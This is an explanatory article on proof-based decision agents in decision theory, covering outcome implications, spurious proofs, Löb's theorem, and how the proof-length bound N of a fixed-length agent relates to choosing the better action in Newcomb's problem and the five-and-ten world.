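# Proof length and search order in agents that decide by searching for proofs

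## What is an agent that decides by searching for proofs?

In decision theory, a proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses its action by searching for mathematical proofs about what its actions lead to. The program can read its own source code and the source code of the world that contains it. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take action 1, the payoff is 5", compares the payoffs in the statements it proves, and takes the action with the highest payoff. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong developed the first such agents from 2010 onwards, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later studied them in papers.

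The model makes precise the old question of what would happen if an agent acted differently. A textbook decision problem comes with a table of options and the payoff of each, but a program that is part of the world has no such table. It runs deterministically, so it will take exactly one action, and "what would happen if it took another" describes a logical impossibility, like 7 being even. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls this a counterpossible, and proof search is one of the two methods it tries for reasoning about counterpossibles. Probability does not remove the difficulty, because an agent that is certain of its own action gives every other action probability zero, and calculating a payoff conditional on an event of probability zero requires dividing by zero (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*,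 2019).

Proof-based agents instead use ordinary logic to get an answer. But in ordinary logic, any "if" claim about an action the agent does not take is true, even if the claim is absurd. So the agent's action can depend on which proofs it finds first and how long it searches.

### Two programs and two worlds

The world program, U(), takes no inputs and returns a number, the payoff. It contains the agent program, A(), which also takes no inputs and returns a number that stands for an action. Both programs are deterministic, and A() can read the full source code of both. It obtains its own source code by quining, a standard trick in which a program carries a template of its text and rebuilds the whole text from it.

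A first example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers have argued over since the 1960s. A reliable predictor offers two boxes. The first holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the chooser to take only the second box, and nothing if it expects the chooser to take both. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned this into a short program, in which action 1 means taking only the second box and action 2 means taking both:

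```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor here is a call to A(), which predicts the agent's action by running the agent. The payoff is 1,000,000 if A() returns 1 and 1,000 if A() returns 2.

The second example is the five-and-ten world. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by someone who cares only about the money:

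```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == 1 else 10
```

Suppose that A() can return only 1, which yields 5, or 2, which yields 10. This example is useful because the world is so simple that if a proof-based agent takes the 5, the fault lies in how it decides.

### Proofs, and how long they are

The agent searches for proofs in a formal system, S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference, where a mechanical procedure can check whether something is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The usual choice for S is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. PA has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of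 induction for every formula of its language. It has no vocabulary for programs, but we can code programs and their runs as numbers, so "A()=1", meaning that A() returns 1, abbreviates a long formula of arithmetic.

The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. A finite alphabet allows only finitely many texts up to a given length, so a program can check every possible proof up to that length and then stop.

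Proof-based agents are definitions to reason about, because on any real machine the bound on proof length would be tiny. In the discussion of his earlier puzzle, *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev guessed that his programs would need a proof of length about 10,000, which means trying some 2^10,000 candidates. A commenter roughly estimated that a home computer could manage length 50, and a computer the size of the universe perhaps 500. Soares and Fallenstein likewise offer their own version as a statement of what "choosing the best action" means.

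S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. S is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The converse fails because a consistent system can prove false statements.

### Outcome implications

The statements that the agent looks for have the form "A()=a implies U()=u", written A()=a ⇒ U()=u. Call them outcome implications; Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, called them moral arguments, because proving one gives the agent a reason to act. In Newcomb's problem S has short proofs of two of them:

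- A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000
- A()=2 ⇒ U()=1,000

The agent needs only the text of U() to find these proofs. It can suppose that A() returns 1 and follow the arithmetic, without examining how A() works. Slepnev's agent collects what it can prove this way and returns the action with the largest payoff, which here is action 1.

The arrow means less than the English word "if". In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Suppose the agent returns 1. Then A()=2 ⇒ U()=1,000 is true, and so are A()=2 ⇒ U()=7 and A()=2 ⇒ U()=1,000,000,000. The first looks like information about the action the agent didn't take, but it is no truer than the others. A commenter on Slepnev's post concluded that the algorithm never establishes that the payoff would have been 1,000 if the agent had taken both boxes.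 That counterfactual has no clear meaning in the model beyond the fact that the search found a certain theorem.

The agent looks for proofs, and not just for true implications, because an implication can be true merely because its premise is false. The same commenter gave an example in which action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent has a module that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Suppose the module assigns 99% to A()=1 ⇒ U()=1 and 99% to A()=2 ⇒ U()=5. The agent compares 1 with 5 and takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false and the second because action 2 does yield 5. The module's estimates were accurate, but the agent gets 995 less than it could have. Slepnev replied that the difference between truth and provability seemed to be "the heart of decision theory". Provability can separate the useful implications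 from the useless ones in a way that truth cannot, but only as long as the agent's search finds the useful ones and leaves out the rest.

An intended proof of an outcome implication is one that follows how the world uses the action, as the two proofs for Newcomb's problem do. A spurious proof is also valid, but it establishes the implication only because the agent does not take the action. The same implication can have both kinds of proof.

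### Why the world is not a function of the action

One could solve either example more simply by replacing every call to A() with 1, running the program, doing the same with 2, and choosing the number that gives the better result. A reader asked Slepnev what his algorithm added to this method, and for worlds where the calls to A() are explicit he conceded, "Admittedly, not much." The algorithm is more useful in worlds where the agent's choice matters at places that do not mention A().

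Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, constructed such a world by giving the predictor a program of its own, here P():

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if P() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

P() returns the same value as A(), but its code may look entirely different. Someone who treats the one visible call to A() as the input will hold P() fixed while varying the action. If P() returns 1, action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,001,000. If P() returns 2, action 1 yields nothing and action 2 yields 1,000. Action 2, taking both boxes, is better by 1,000 in each case, so an agent built on this method chooses it. P() therefore also returns 2, and the agent gets 1,000.

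A proof search has no input to vary, because U() is a constant program whose text fixes a single number. The agent must infer how that number depends on its action. If S can prove that P() and A() return the same value, it can also prove A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 ⇒ U()=1,000, and the agent takes one box. Nesov concluded that a problem statement should leave out the dependence of payoff on action, since finding it is most of the work of deciding. He argued that stating one connection explicitly tempts people to favour it over others that matter just as much. If a problem is given as a function of the action, he would substitute A() for the argument, disregard where the substitution was made, and let the agent find all the connections itself.

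Nesov called this kind of influence ambient control. The agent affects the payoff through every part of the world whose behaviour it can infer from statements about its action, wherever those parts are. Soares and Fallenstein stress that methods that represent the world as a causal graph need someone to mark which nodes are the agent and which are copies of it, and that person may miss a copy written in another programming language. A proof about the outcome accounts for the copies implicitly. If P() matches A() but S cannot prove it, the agent cannot take the match into account.

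### What S can prove about the agent

The action of A() is a fact of arithmetic, and S can prove it. Suppose that in the five-and-ten world A() runs for a while and returns 2. The run is a finite series of steps, each of which follows from the one before by a simple rule. Written out in the language of S, that series becomes a proof:

1. S proves A()=2, by going through the computation step by step.
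2. S proves that 2 is not 1, and hence that A() does not return 1.
3. From "A() does not return 1", S proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=u for any number u at all, by the rule that a false premise implies everything.

So once A() has returned 2, S can prove A()=1 ⇒ U()=5, A()=1 ⇒ U()=0 and A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000. Had A() returned 1, S could have proved every claim about action 2, including A()=2 ⇒ U()=0. A better proof system would not avoid this, because the statements are true and proving them takes very little arithmetic. Nesov traced this to a standard result about Robinson arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, in the discussion under his *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010). For any computation that finishes, Robinson arithmetic proves the correct result and refutes every incorrect one.

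The idea still works because the agent stops searching. Nesov distinguished what S can prove from what the agent proves before it acts. A proof that writes out the computation has to describe the whole run of A(), including its search through all the shorter proofs, so the agent cannot expect to find that proof in time. It is harder to tell whether the agent can find a shorter proof, and two theorems about what a formal system can prove about itself are relevant to that question.

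### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if S is consistent and can do a modest amount of arithmetic, then S cannot prove its own consistency. People outside the system may have excellent grounds for believing that PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove it.

If PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a system that is consistent but unsound. It is consistent because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. It is unsound because the new axiom is false.

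Because of the theorem, an observer can use some arguments about an agent that the agent cannot use itself. Slepnev gave an example in the comments on his cooperation puzzle. A program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns the same value as its opponent, and returns 0 otherwise. Its opponent always returns 0. An observer can easily see that the first program will return 0, because returning 1 would require a proof in S of a false statement, and S is sound. But the program cannot use this argument in its own search, because the argument relies on the soundness of S, which S can neither prove nor assume.

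Let Prov(P) be the statement that S proves P. If S is sound, then Prov(P) ⇒ P is true for every statement P, but S can prove this implication only when it also proves P. This is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved. Gödel's second theorem follows by taking P to be "0=1". Prov(P) ⇒ P then amounts to the claim that S is consistent, so if S proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0=1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability.

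The proof is short. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, yields a sentence B that S can prove equivalent to "Prov(B) ⇒ P". Assume that S proves Prov(P) ⇒ P. Then:

1. S proves that if it proves B, it also proves "Prov(B) ⇒ P", because the two are equivalent.
2. S proves that if it proves B, it also proves Prov(B), because S can verify its own proofs.
3. Putting these together, S proves Prov(B) ⇒ Prov(P).
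4. With the assumption, S proves Prov(B) ⇒ P.
5. That is just what B is equivalent to, so S proves B.
6. S can verify that proof, so it proves Prov(B), and by line 4 it proves P.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* gives a similar argument with "I am Santa Claus" in place of P. The conclusion does not follow because S does not prove the argument's plausible-looking assumption that if "I am Santa Claus" is provable, then it is true.

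The easy half of Slepnev's cooperation puzzle shows the theorem at work in a program:

```
def main():
    if S has a proof, of length at most N, that main() == 1:
        return 1
    return 0
```

This program returns 1, although 0 also seems consistent at first, since the program returns 0 if there is no proof. S proves from the code that if there is a proof of "main() returns 1" within the bound, then main() returns 1. Apart from the bound, this is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so S proves that main() returns 1. The program returns 1 because its search finds this proof.

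The bound needs separate treatment because Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length and the program stops at N. On a wiki page also titled *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, under his user name Cousin it, redid the derivation in twelve steps and put a length limit on every use of "provable". The result holds if N is large enough to accommodate all the limits. A commenter asked whether the required length could always outgrow N. Slepnev had what he called only a very rough argument that it would not, which was that the proofs grow with the complexity of describing the numbers involved, and an enormous number can have a short description.

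The program returns 1 because it can prove that it returns 1, and it can prove this because it acts on such proofs. An agent that acts on outcome implications can reason in the same kind of loop, which can lead it to choose the worse action.

### From updateless decision theory to proof search

This line of work began with Wei Dai (2009), who asked readers in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence (AI), with access to its own source code. Every program that calls the algorithm will receive the output it returns, and so will every program that calls a different but logically equivalent algorithm. The algorithm should therefore choose the output whose consequences across all these programs it most prefers. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent does not explicitly revise its probabilities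 when it makes an observation. It grew out of forum discussions of Eliezer Yudkowsky's then-unpublished timeless decision theory, which already treated an agent's choice as taking effect in more places than the agent's own location.

Dai's algorithm works out logical consequences by consulting a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he assumed exists without describing how it works. On 12 August 2010, Slepnev replaced this subroutine with a search for proofs. He claimed credit only for the formalization and said that it built on Nesov's idea of ambient control, which built on Dai's theory, which built on Yudkowsky's. He said the formalization gives the agent a usable notion of what it "could" do itself, but that if the agent reasons about another agent's options in the same way, "it will fail miserably".

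Nesov published the argument about constant programs on 5 September 2010 and generalized it in October so that the payoff need not come from a program. In this version, one set of axioms defines the action and another defines the utility. Neither has to mention the other, and the agent's proofs connect the two. The wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory*, by Nesov and others, describes the result as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of the intuition module.

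Once the agent is a definite program, one can ask whether it takes the 10. The answer turns on how it searches, and the literature has several designs:

- The fixed-length agent examines every proof up to a length bound N and returns the action with the highest payoff among the outcome implications it has proved.
- The first-proof agent goes through proofs in some order, stops when it has an outcome implication for each action, and takes the action with the better payoff.
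- The oracle agent consults a halting oracle, an imagined device that decides at once whether a program halts and so whether S proves a statement, and it follows the chicken rule: if S proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action immediately.
- The payoff-ordered agent of Soares and Fallenstein, which also needs an oracle, runs through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that S proves to imply the outcome in question.
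- The guarded agent does without an oracle and applies the chicken rule only to proofs below a stated length, before it begins to look for outcome implications.

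## When does searching all proofs up to a fixed length pick the best action?

The fixed-length agent is the design in Slepnev's post of August 2010, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. It goes through every text of up to N symbols, picks out the ones that are valid proofs in S of an outcome implication, and returns the action that goes with the highest payoff:

```
def A():
    best_action = 1
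    best_payoff = -infinity
    for each text p of at most N symbols:
        if p is a proof in S of "A()=a implies U()=u" and u > best_payoff:
            best_action = a
            best_payoff = u
    return best_action
```

One reader worried that if the world contained two copies of the agent, each would keep running the other forever. Slepnev answered that the agent always finishes because it only checks proofs about itself and the world, up to a fixed length, and never runs either. The same reader asked what happens if the search finds no proof, and Slepnev suggested returning a random action, or zero. The version above returns action 1 in that case. If two actions tie, it returns the one whose proof it found first.

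### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, taking only the second box (action 1) yields 1,000,000 and taking both (action 2) yields 1,000. Suppose the length limit N is 10,000 symbols and each of the two intended proofs takes a few hundred. The agent finds both proofs, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and returns action 1.

That would settle the matter if these were the only outcome implications it could find. But every implication about the action it doesn't take is true, and some of them might have proofs of under 10,000 symbols. Consider what a few of these would do to the choice:

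- A()=2 ⇒ U()=7. The agent already has a proof with 1,000,000 in it, so this changes nothing.
- A()=1 ⇒ U()=0. The agent keeps the highest payoff it has found for action 1, which is 1,000,000, so this changes nothing either. (In fact S can't prove it if S is sound, because the agent does return 1 and does get the million.)
- A()=2 ⇒ U()=2,000,000. This one would change the choice. The agent would return 2, the predictor would leave the second box empty, and the payoff would be 1,000. But then S would have proved something false, so a sound S has no such proof.

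Slepnev called the reason the algorithm works "very weird". An implication that makes an action look worse than it is can't displace a better one that the agent has also found. If an implication makes an action look better than all the others, the agent takes that action, so the implication has to be true.

### The condition on N

The same reasoning works for any world in which each action has an intended proof. Let L be the length of the longest intended proof, counting only the shortest one for each action. Call the payoff in an action's intended proof its intended payoff. If S is sound and N is at least L, the agent takes an action with the highest intended payoff.

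1. Let a be the action the agent returns, and v the payoff in the implication it acts on. S proves A()=a ⇒ U()=v, so this implication is true. Its premise is true as well, because the agent returns a. So the agent's real payoff is v.
2. The intended implication for a is also true, and it has the same true premise. So the intended payoff of a is the real payoff, v.
3. Take any other action b. Since N is at least L, the agent found the intended implication for b. It chose the highest payoff it found, so v is at least the intended payoff of b.

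The proof allows for any number of spurious proofs in the search. A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) later concluded independently that a long enough search would also find the non-spurious proofs. Slepnev agreed and said that these "will 'kill' the spurious ones", which was the idea of the 2010 post.

Line 1 holds for any N at which the search finds something. The agent's payoff is always the highest number in any outcome implication it has found. Line 1 doesn't mention intended proofs, which helps because nobody has a precise definition of one. Saying that the agent took the *best* action requires that notion, but showing that it got the payoff it acted on does not.

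The argument also works if S is only consistent rather than sound. A() and U() both finish, so a proof in S can write out each run and establish what it returns. Suppose the agent returns a, and S proves a false implication A()=a ⇒ U()=v. S also proves A()=a, so it proves U()=v. But the implication is false, so U() returns some other number, and S proves that too, which makes S inconsistent.

*A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018) proposes that an agent should find every function f for which it can prove that the payoff is f of its action, rate each action by the highest value any of these functions gives it, and choose the action with the highest rating. To lead such an agent to a worse action, a proof would have to rate that action at least as high as the true best one, and taking the action would then refute the proof. If the agent searches only up to some maximum length, the three lines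 above show that the problem doesn't come back as long as the intended proofs fit within the limit. One reply cautioned that with such a limit "nobody knows if the problem comes back or not", which is too pessimistic as a general statement, though we may not know whether the proofs fit.

Choosing the maximum also matters in a related model. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent with a halting oracle. For each action, the agent tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that S can prove. Benson-Tilsen showed that this agent is certain to do well, whatever the real payoffs are, only if the order for every action starts with the highest possible payoff. The fixed-length agent gets the same protection without a special order, because it searches all proofs up to length N before comparing payoffs.

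The result compares the actions open to this agent, not the agent with other programs. Suppose a world reads the source code of A() and returns 0 if that code contains a proof search, and 10 otherwise. Both actions then yield 0, so whichever one the agent picks is a best action, but a one-line program that always returns 1 gets 10. When a reader asked about worlds that look at more than the agent's output, Slepnev conceded that "all bets are off" if the world inspects the agent's code or counts its steps, since such a world can single out any given algorithm for a penalty.

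### Whether the search finds spurious implications at all

A reader of the 2010 post argued for the stronger claim that in Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove only the two intended implications. The reader reasoned that a consistent S can prove only the real payoff for the action the agent takes. Suppose S could prove two different payoffs for the other action. Then it could prove that taking that action leads to a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies anything, S could also prove that the action yields a payoff higher than anything else on the list. The agent would then have taken that action, which contradicts the assumption that it didn't.

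This is correct if "can prove" means "can prove at any length" and the agent really looks at proofs of any length. But the agent stops at N, and the proof of the enormous payoff is longer than the proofs it is built from. We can see how much longer in the five-and-ten world, where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. Suppose there is a spurious proof, s symbols long, that action 1 yields 0. Let the intended proof that it yields 5 be k symbols long. Together they give:

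1. A()=1 ⇒ U()=0, by the spurious proof (s symbols).
2. A()=1 ⇒ U()=5, by the intended proof (k symbols).
3. U() can't return both 0 and 5, so A() does not return 1.
4. So A()=1 ⇒ U()=11, because a false premise implies everything.

If lines 3 and 4 take c symbols, the whole proof has s + k + c symbols. If this is at most N, the agent finds line 4 and acts on a payoff of 11 or more. No action in this world yields more than 10, so S would have proved something false. Therefore, if S is sound, any proof of a wrong payoff for action 1 must be longer than N − k − c symbols.

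With made-up values of 10,000 for N, 300 for k and 200 for c, no proof of up to 9,500 symbols gives a wrong payoff for action 1. The argument doesn't cover proofs of 9,501 to 10,000 symbols. If one of them shows that action 1 yields 0, the agent finds it, ignores it because 10 is higher, and takes the 10.

Suppose instead that both intended proofs take 300 symbols and N is also 300. N equals L, so the agent is certain to take the 10. But the combined proof needs more than 500 symbols, so the reader's argument rules out no spurious proofs. N must be at least L for the agent to choose well, and considerably larger than L before we can say that its list of implications contains no spurious ones.

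The same calculation limits what the agent can prove about itself. Suppose S has a proof that A() does not return 1. Adding line 4 takes only a few more symbols, and if the extended proof still fits within N, the agent acts on a payoff that doesn't exist. So any proof that the agent won't take the 5 must be almost as long as N, or longer.

### Why the agent can't predict its own choice

We have just proved in a few lines that the agent takes the 10. If the same proof could be written in S within N symbols, S would have a short proof that the agent doesn't take the 5. But we have seen that a sound S has no such proof, so our argument must include a step that can't be proved in S within N symbols.

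The reader who asked about this on Slepnev's post found the answer himself. Once the agent has found proofs that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, an observer concludes that it will return 2. This conclusion requires that no other proof within N gives a higher payoff for action 1. We know there is no such proof because we assume that S is consistent. An inconsistent S proves everything, including that action 1 yields 42, and the agent might find that proof too. By Gödel's second theorem, S can't prove its own consistency, so our argument can't be carried out within S. Slepnev made the same point to another reader, who wanted two agents to cooperate by predicting each other. A proof that an agent will make a particular choice must also show that the agent won't find another proof of a higher payoff.

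One might try to get around this by simply telling S that the agent maximizes. A commenter proposed an axiom to this effect: if action a implies a higher payoff than action b, the agent doesn't take b. Another contributor replied that the axiom makes S inconsistent. In the five-and-ten world it happens like this:

1. S proves that action 1 implies 5 and action 2 implies 10. By the axiom, the agent doesn't take action 1. So it takes action 2.
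2. Since the agent doesn't take action 1, S proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000,000.
3. That is more than 10. By the axiom, the agent doesn't take action 2, which contradicts line 1.

The axiom differs from the agent's code, which S has and which the axiom resembles, because it refers to all *true* implications rather than only those with a *proof of at most N symbols*. Every implication about an action not taken is true. The commenter who found the contradiction concluded that the rules for turning arguments into actions shouldn't be among the axioms the agent uses to produce the arguments. An outside observer can use these rules to check whether the agent is doing well.

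This also explains why the agent can compare options even though it will take only one. At most one of its implications has a true premise, but, as Nesov noted in *Controlling Constant Programs*, the agent can't prove which premises are false.

The barrier only rules out short proofs, though. S can't prove that it is consistent, but it can prove, for example, that no contradiction has a proof of at most 10,000 symbols. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* pointed to similar results for ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. For each number n, ZF proves that it contains no contradiction with a proof of length n or less, and the length of that proof grows only as a polynomial in n. S can also always prove what the agent does by writing out its whole run. So S does prove that the agent takes the 10, but if S is sound, no such proof can be much shorter than N symbols. A larger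 N doesn't give the agent this knowledge either, because it makes a different agent with a longer search, and proofs about that agent's choice have to be longer too.

### When N is too small

Suppose now that N is smaller than L. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a version of the five-and-ten world that makes this easy to see. The world does a long and complicated computation before it pays out the 10:

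```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    slow()
    return 10
```

The proof that action 1 yields 5 is as short as before, because it doesn't involve slow(). The proof that action 2 yields 10 has to show that slow() finishes. If slow() were a plain loop that counts to a trillion, S would have a short proof of this by induction. But suppose slow() is so irregular that the shortest proof takes 5,000,000 symbols.

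An agent with N = 10,000 finds A()=1 ⇒ U()=5 and nothing useful about action 2. The highest payoff on its list is 5, so it returns 1 and gets 5. It hasn't made a logical error, since the implication is true and, by line 1 of the proof, it must get exactly the payoff it acted on. It takes the 5 only because it has no information about action 2. It hasn't proved that the 10 is out of reach, or that it won't take action 2. If it had a short proof that it won't take action 2, it would also have a proof that action 2 yields 11, and would take action 2.

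When N is smaller than L, whether the agent still acts correctly depends on which action's proof is too long. If we move slow() to the other branch, so that the delay comes before the 5, the same agent finds only A()=2 ⇒ U()=10 and correctly takes the 10, even though N is still smaller than L. The earlier proof needs line 3 only for the best action. If the agent has found that action's intended implication, the payoff it acts on is at least as high as the best action's, and by line 1 it really gets that payoff. So N needs to cover only the intended proof for the best action. But whoever sets N doesn't know beforehand which action is best and has to allow for all of them, so N must again be at least L.

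More generally, the agent gets at least the highest intended payoff among the actions whose intended proofs fit within N. As N grows, more actions come within range, so this guarantee never gets worse as long as the payoffs don't depend on N. The payoffs can depend on N if the world contains a predictor with a limited ability to prove things.

In some worlds, a short search can't establish what any action yields. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a separate program P() that returns the same value as A() but has different code. To prove what either action yields, S must first prove that P() and A() match. If that takes more than N symbols, the agent may find no outcome implication for either action. It can easily prove that taking both boxes adds 1,000 whatever is in the second box, but it can't use this because it looks only for exact payoffs. It therefore takes its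 default action without having proved what either action yields. With the default of action 1 it gets 1,000,000, and with a default of action 2 it would get 1,000.

One contributor to the 2010 discussion suggested that the agent could use incomplete proofs by looking for proofs of statements like "if X is true and I take action a, the payoff is u", where X is any unproved assumption. It would then average the payoffs for each action, giving more weight to those that rest on shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", which is about as short as an assumption gets and lets the agent prove any payoff for any action, so the averages mean nothing. The fixed-length agent avoids inflated payoffs because it makes the premise of its chosen implication true by acting on it, but it can't make X true in the same way.

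So the agent's success depends on a number that someone has to choose. Slepnev criticized his own design for this a year later in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), calling the limit "a magic constant in the code" and objecting that it can't be derived from the world program alone. In the world with slow(), an agent with N = 10,000 takes the 5 and an otherwise identical agent with N = 10,000,000 takes the 10. Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then needs another rule for when to stop. If it stops once it has an implication for every action, Slepnev warned, it may find a spurious one before the intended one.

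## How long a search does a given world need?

The designer of a fixed-length agent must set N, and the agent is certain to choose well if N is at least L, the length of the longest intended proof it needs. The length of the world program's code gives a lower bound on L, and the program's running time gives an upper bound. These bounds can be extremely far apart, and no formula based on the code's length can determine where L lies between them.

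### A lower bound from the code

A proof ends with the statement it proves, so it is at least as long as that statement. In "A()=2 ⇒ U()=10", "U()" stands for the whole text of the world program, coded as a number, so L is normally at least the length of the world's code. A statement about a very repetitive program might instead use a description shorter than the program's text. Even code that never runs counts toward the length. If a world contains a million irregular lines that neither action reaches, a proof about that world still has to include them to identify the program.

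The length of a statement also depends on how S writes numbers. A program of 1,000 bits corresponds to a number of up to about 10^301. Textbook arithmetic writes the number n as n successor symbols followed by a zero, so one statement about this small program could take 10^301 symbols. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, builds each number from its binary digits, so the length of its name is proportional to the number of digits. The statement then takes a few thousand symbols. The lengths below assume this notation.

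### An upper bound from the running time

Pudlak shows that when S proves the result of a computation by writing out the run, the length of the proof is at most polynomial in the length of the run, even in Robinson arithmetic. The proof describes the run as a string of zeros and ones. The string is a correct record if each small group of its bits fits one of a fixed list of patterns that express the machine's rules. The proof checks the groups one at a time and combines the results.

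An intended proof starts from the assumption that A() returns, say, 2, uses this value wherever U() calls A(), and contains only the remaining steps of U(). This leaves out the agent's search through some 2^N texts, which is part of the real run of U(), so the running time that matters is the time the world takes apart from the agent.

The length of proof a world needs can depend on N, the agent's own limit on proof length. If the predictor P() in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem does a proof search as long as the agent's, a proof that writes out the run of P() is far longer than N. The agent then needs to prove from the code of P() and A() that they match, without running either.

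### A loop of 10^100 passes

The running time is only an upper bound, and L can be far below it. Suppose that slow(), the delay before the larger payoff in Slepnev's version of the five-and-ten world, is a plain loop:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    i = 0
    while i < 10**100:
        i = i + 1
    return 10
```

A proof that follows the second branch step by step needs at least one line for each pass through the loop, so it has more than 10^100 lines. *Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) quotes a crude estimate of 10^80 particles of ordinary matter in the universe, so nobody could write this proof down even with one symbol on every particle.

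But S also has a short proof, by induction:

1. After 0 passes, i is 0.
2. Suppose that after n passes i is n, and that n is less than 10^100. Then the program makes another pass, after which i is n + 1.
3. So after 10^100 passes, i is 10^100.
4. The test at the top of the loop now fails, and the program returns 10.

The number of passes affects the length of this proof only because the proof has to include that number, and 10^100 has 333 digits in binary. Increasing the number of passes to 10^200 would add about 330 digits wherever the number appears.

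If S can prove lines 1 and 2 but has no induction axiom for concluding that the statement holds for every number, it can still avoid going through the passes one by one, which would take 10^100 applications of line 2. Pudlak gives a much faster method. S defines a narrower property that also carries over to sums and products, then builds up to 10^100 from its binary digits in a few hundred doublings and additions. The length of the resulting proof grows as the square of the number of digits, so here it is about 111,000 times some constant.

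Both short proofs are possible because the loop is regular, so that a description of one pass covers all of them.

### Why code length gives no upper bound

To set N from the size of the world, we would need a computable function f such that L is at most f(n) in every world that finishes and has n symbols of code. No such function exists, because we could use it to solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it ever finishes. No program can do this correctly in all cases, a theorem that Calude and Staiger call arguably the most important result in computability theory.

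Take any program task() that has no inputs, and put it at the start of the five-and-ten world:

```
def U():
    task()
    return 5 if A() == 1 else 10
```

A() is a fixed-length agent, so it always finishes, and it returns 1 or 2. Assume that S is sound and that f exists. Then we could find out whether task() finishes:

1. Count the symbols in this world's code, call the number n, and calculate f(n).
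2. Go through every text of up to f(n) symbols, looking for proofs in S of A()=1 ⇒ U()=5 and of A()=2 ⇒ U()=10.
3. If task() finishes, both implications have intended proofs. By assumption these are no longer than f(n), so the search finds both.
4. If task() never finishes, U() returns nothing. The agent still takes one of the two actions, and the implication for that action is false, since its premise is true and its conclusion is not. A sound S doesn't prove it, so the search finds at most one of the two.

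The search would answer the question for every program, which is impossible. So f doesn't exist.

The argument rules out every computable function, including 10^n and functions that grow far faster. Allowing finitely many exceptions doesn't help, because we could raise f to cover them. Nor can a program pick out exactly those finishing worlds in which L is greater than f(n). If one could, we could use it to decide whether task() finishes in the world above. If the program picked that world out, we would know that task() finishes, and if it didn't, we could find out by searching up to f(n).

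Calude and Staiger prove the same for theorems in general. For every computable function f, a consistent system with enough arithmetic has theorems of some length n whose shortest proofs have length at least f(n), and no program can decide which theorems these are. This applies to PA and to the usual set theory. It doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, because a program can decide which of its statements are theorems. The program can then bound the proof length needed for theorems of length n by finding a proof of each one and taking the length of the longest. But such a system is too weak to describe how arbitrary programs run, so a proof-based agent has little use for it.

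A program can use little memory to recognize that a statement is true even when every proof of it in S is very long. For any computable function f, Calude and Staiger show that there is an infinite set of theorems, and a program that recognizes them, such that the shortest proof of each theorem has length at least f(m), where m is the amount of memory the program uses on that theorem.

The halting argument confirms Slepnev's complaint about the "magic constant", at least for any rule that uses only the size of the world program. A builder who also knows that the world takes at most t steps, not counting the agent's, can use the upper bound from the running time to find an N that is certain to be enough. Some programming languages allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop begins, so every program in them finishes, and the builder can calculate such a t from the code.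 But in the world with the loop, the running-time bound gives an N above 10^100 even though a short proof exists. A builder who instead finds t by running the world once with each action already knows what each action yields and no longer needs the agent.

### The same world in different proof systems

L also depends on S, though some choices in setting up S make little difference. Pudlak reports that one can translate a proof from any of the most common systems of logic into any other with at most a polynomial increase in length.

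Forbidding lemmas can make proofs vastly longer. The cut rule lets a proof establish a statement once, as a lemma, and then use it elsewhere. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that every theorem provable with this rule is also provable without it. But Pudlak constructs a series of statements whose proofs grow only polynomially with the rule, while the number of lines they need without it grows as a tower of exponentials. The sixth statement needs at least 2^65,536 lines, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

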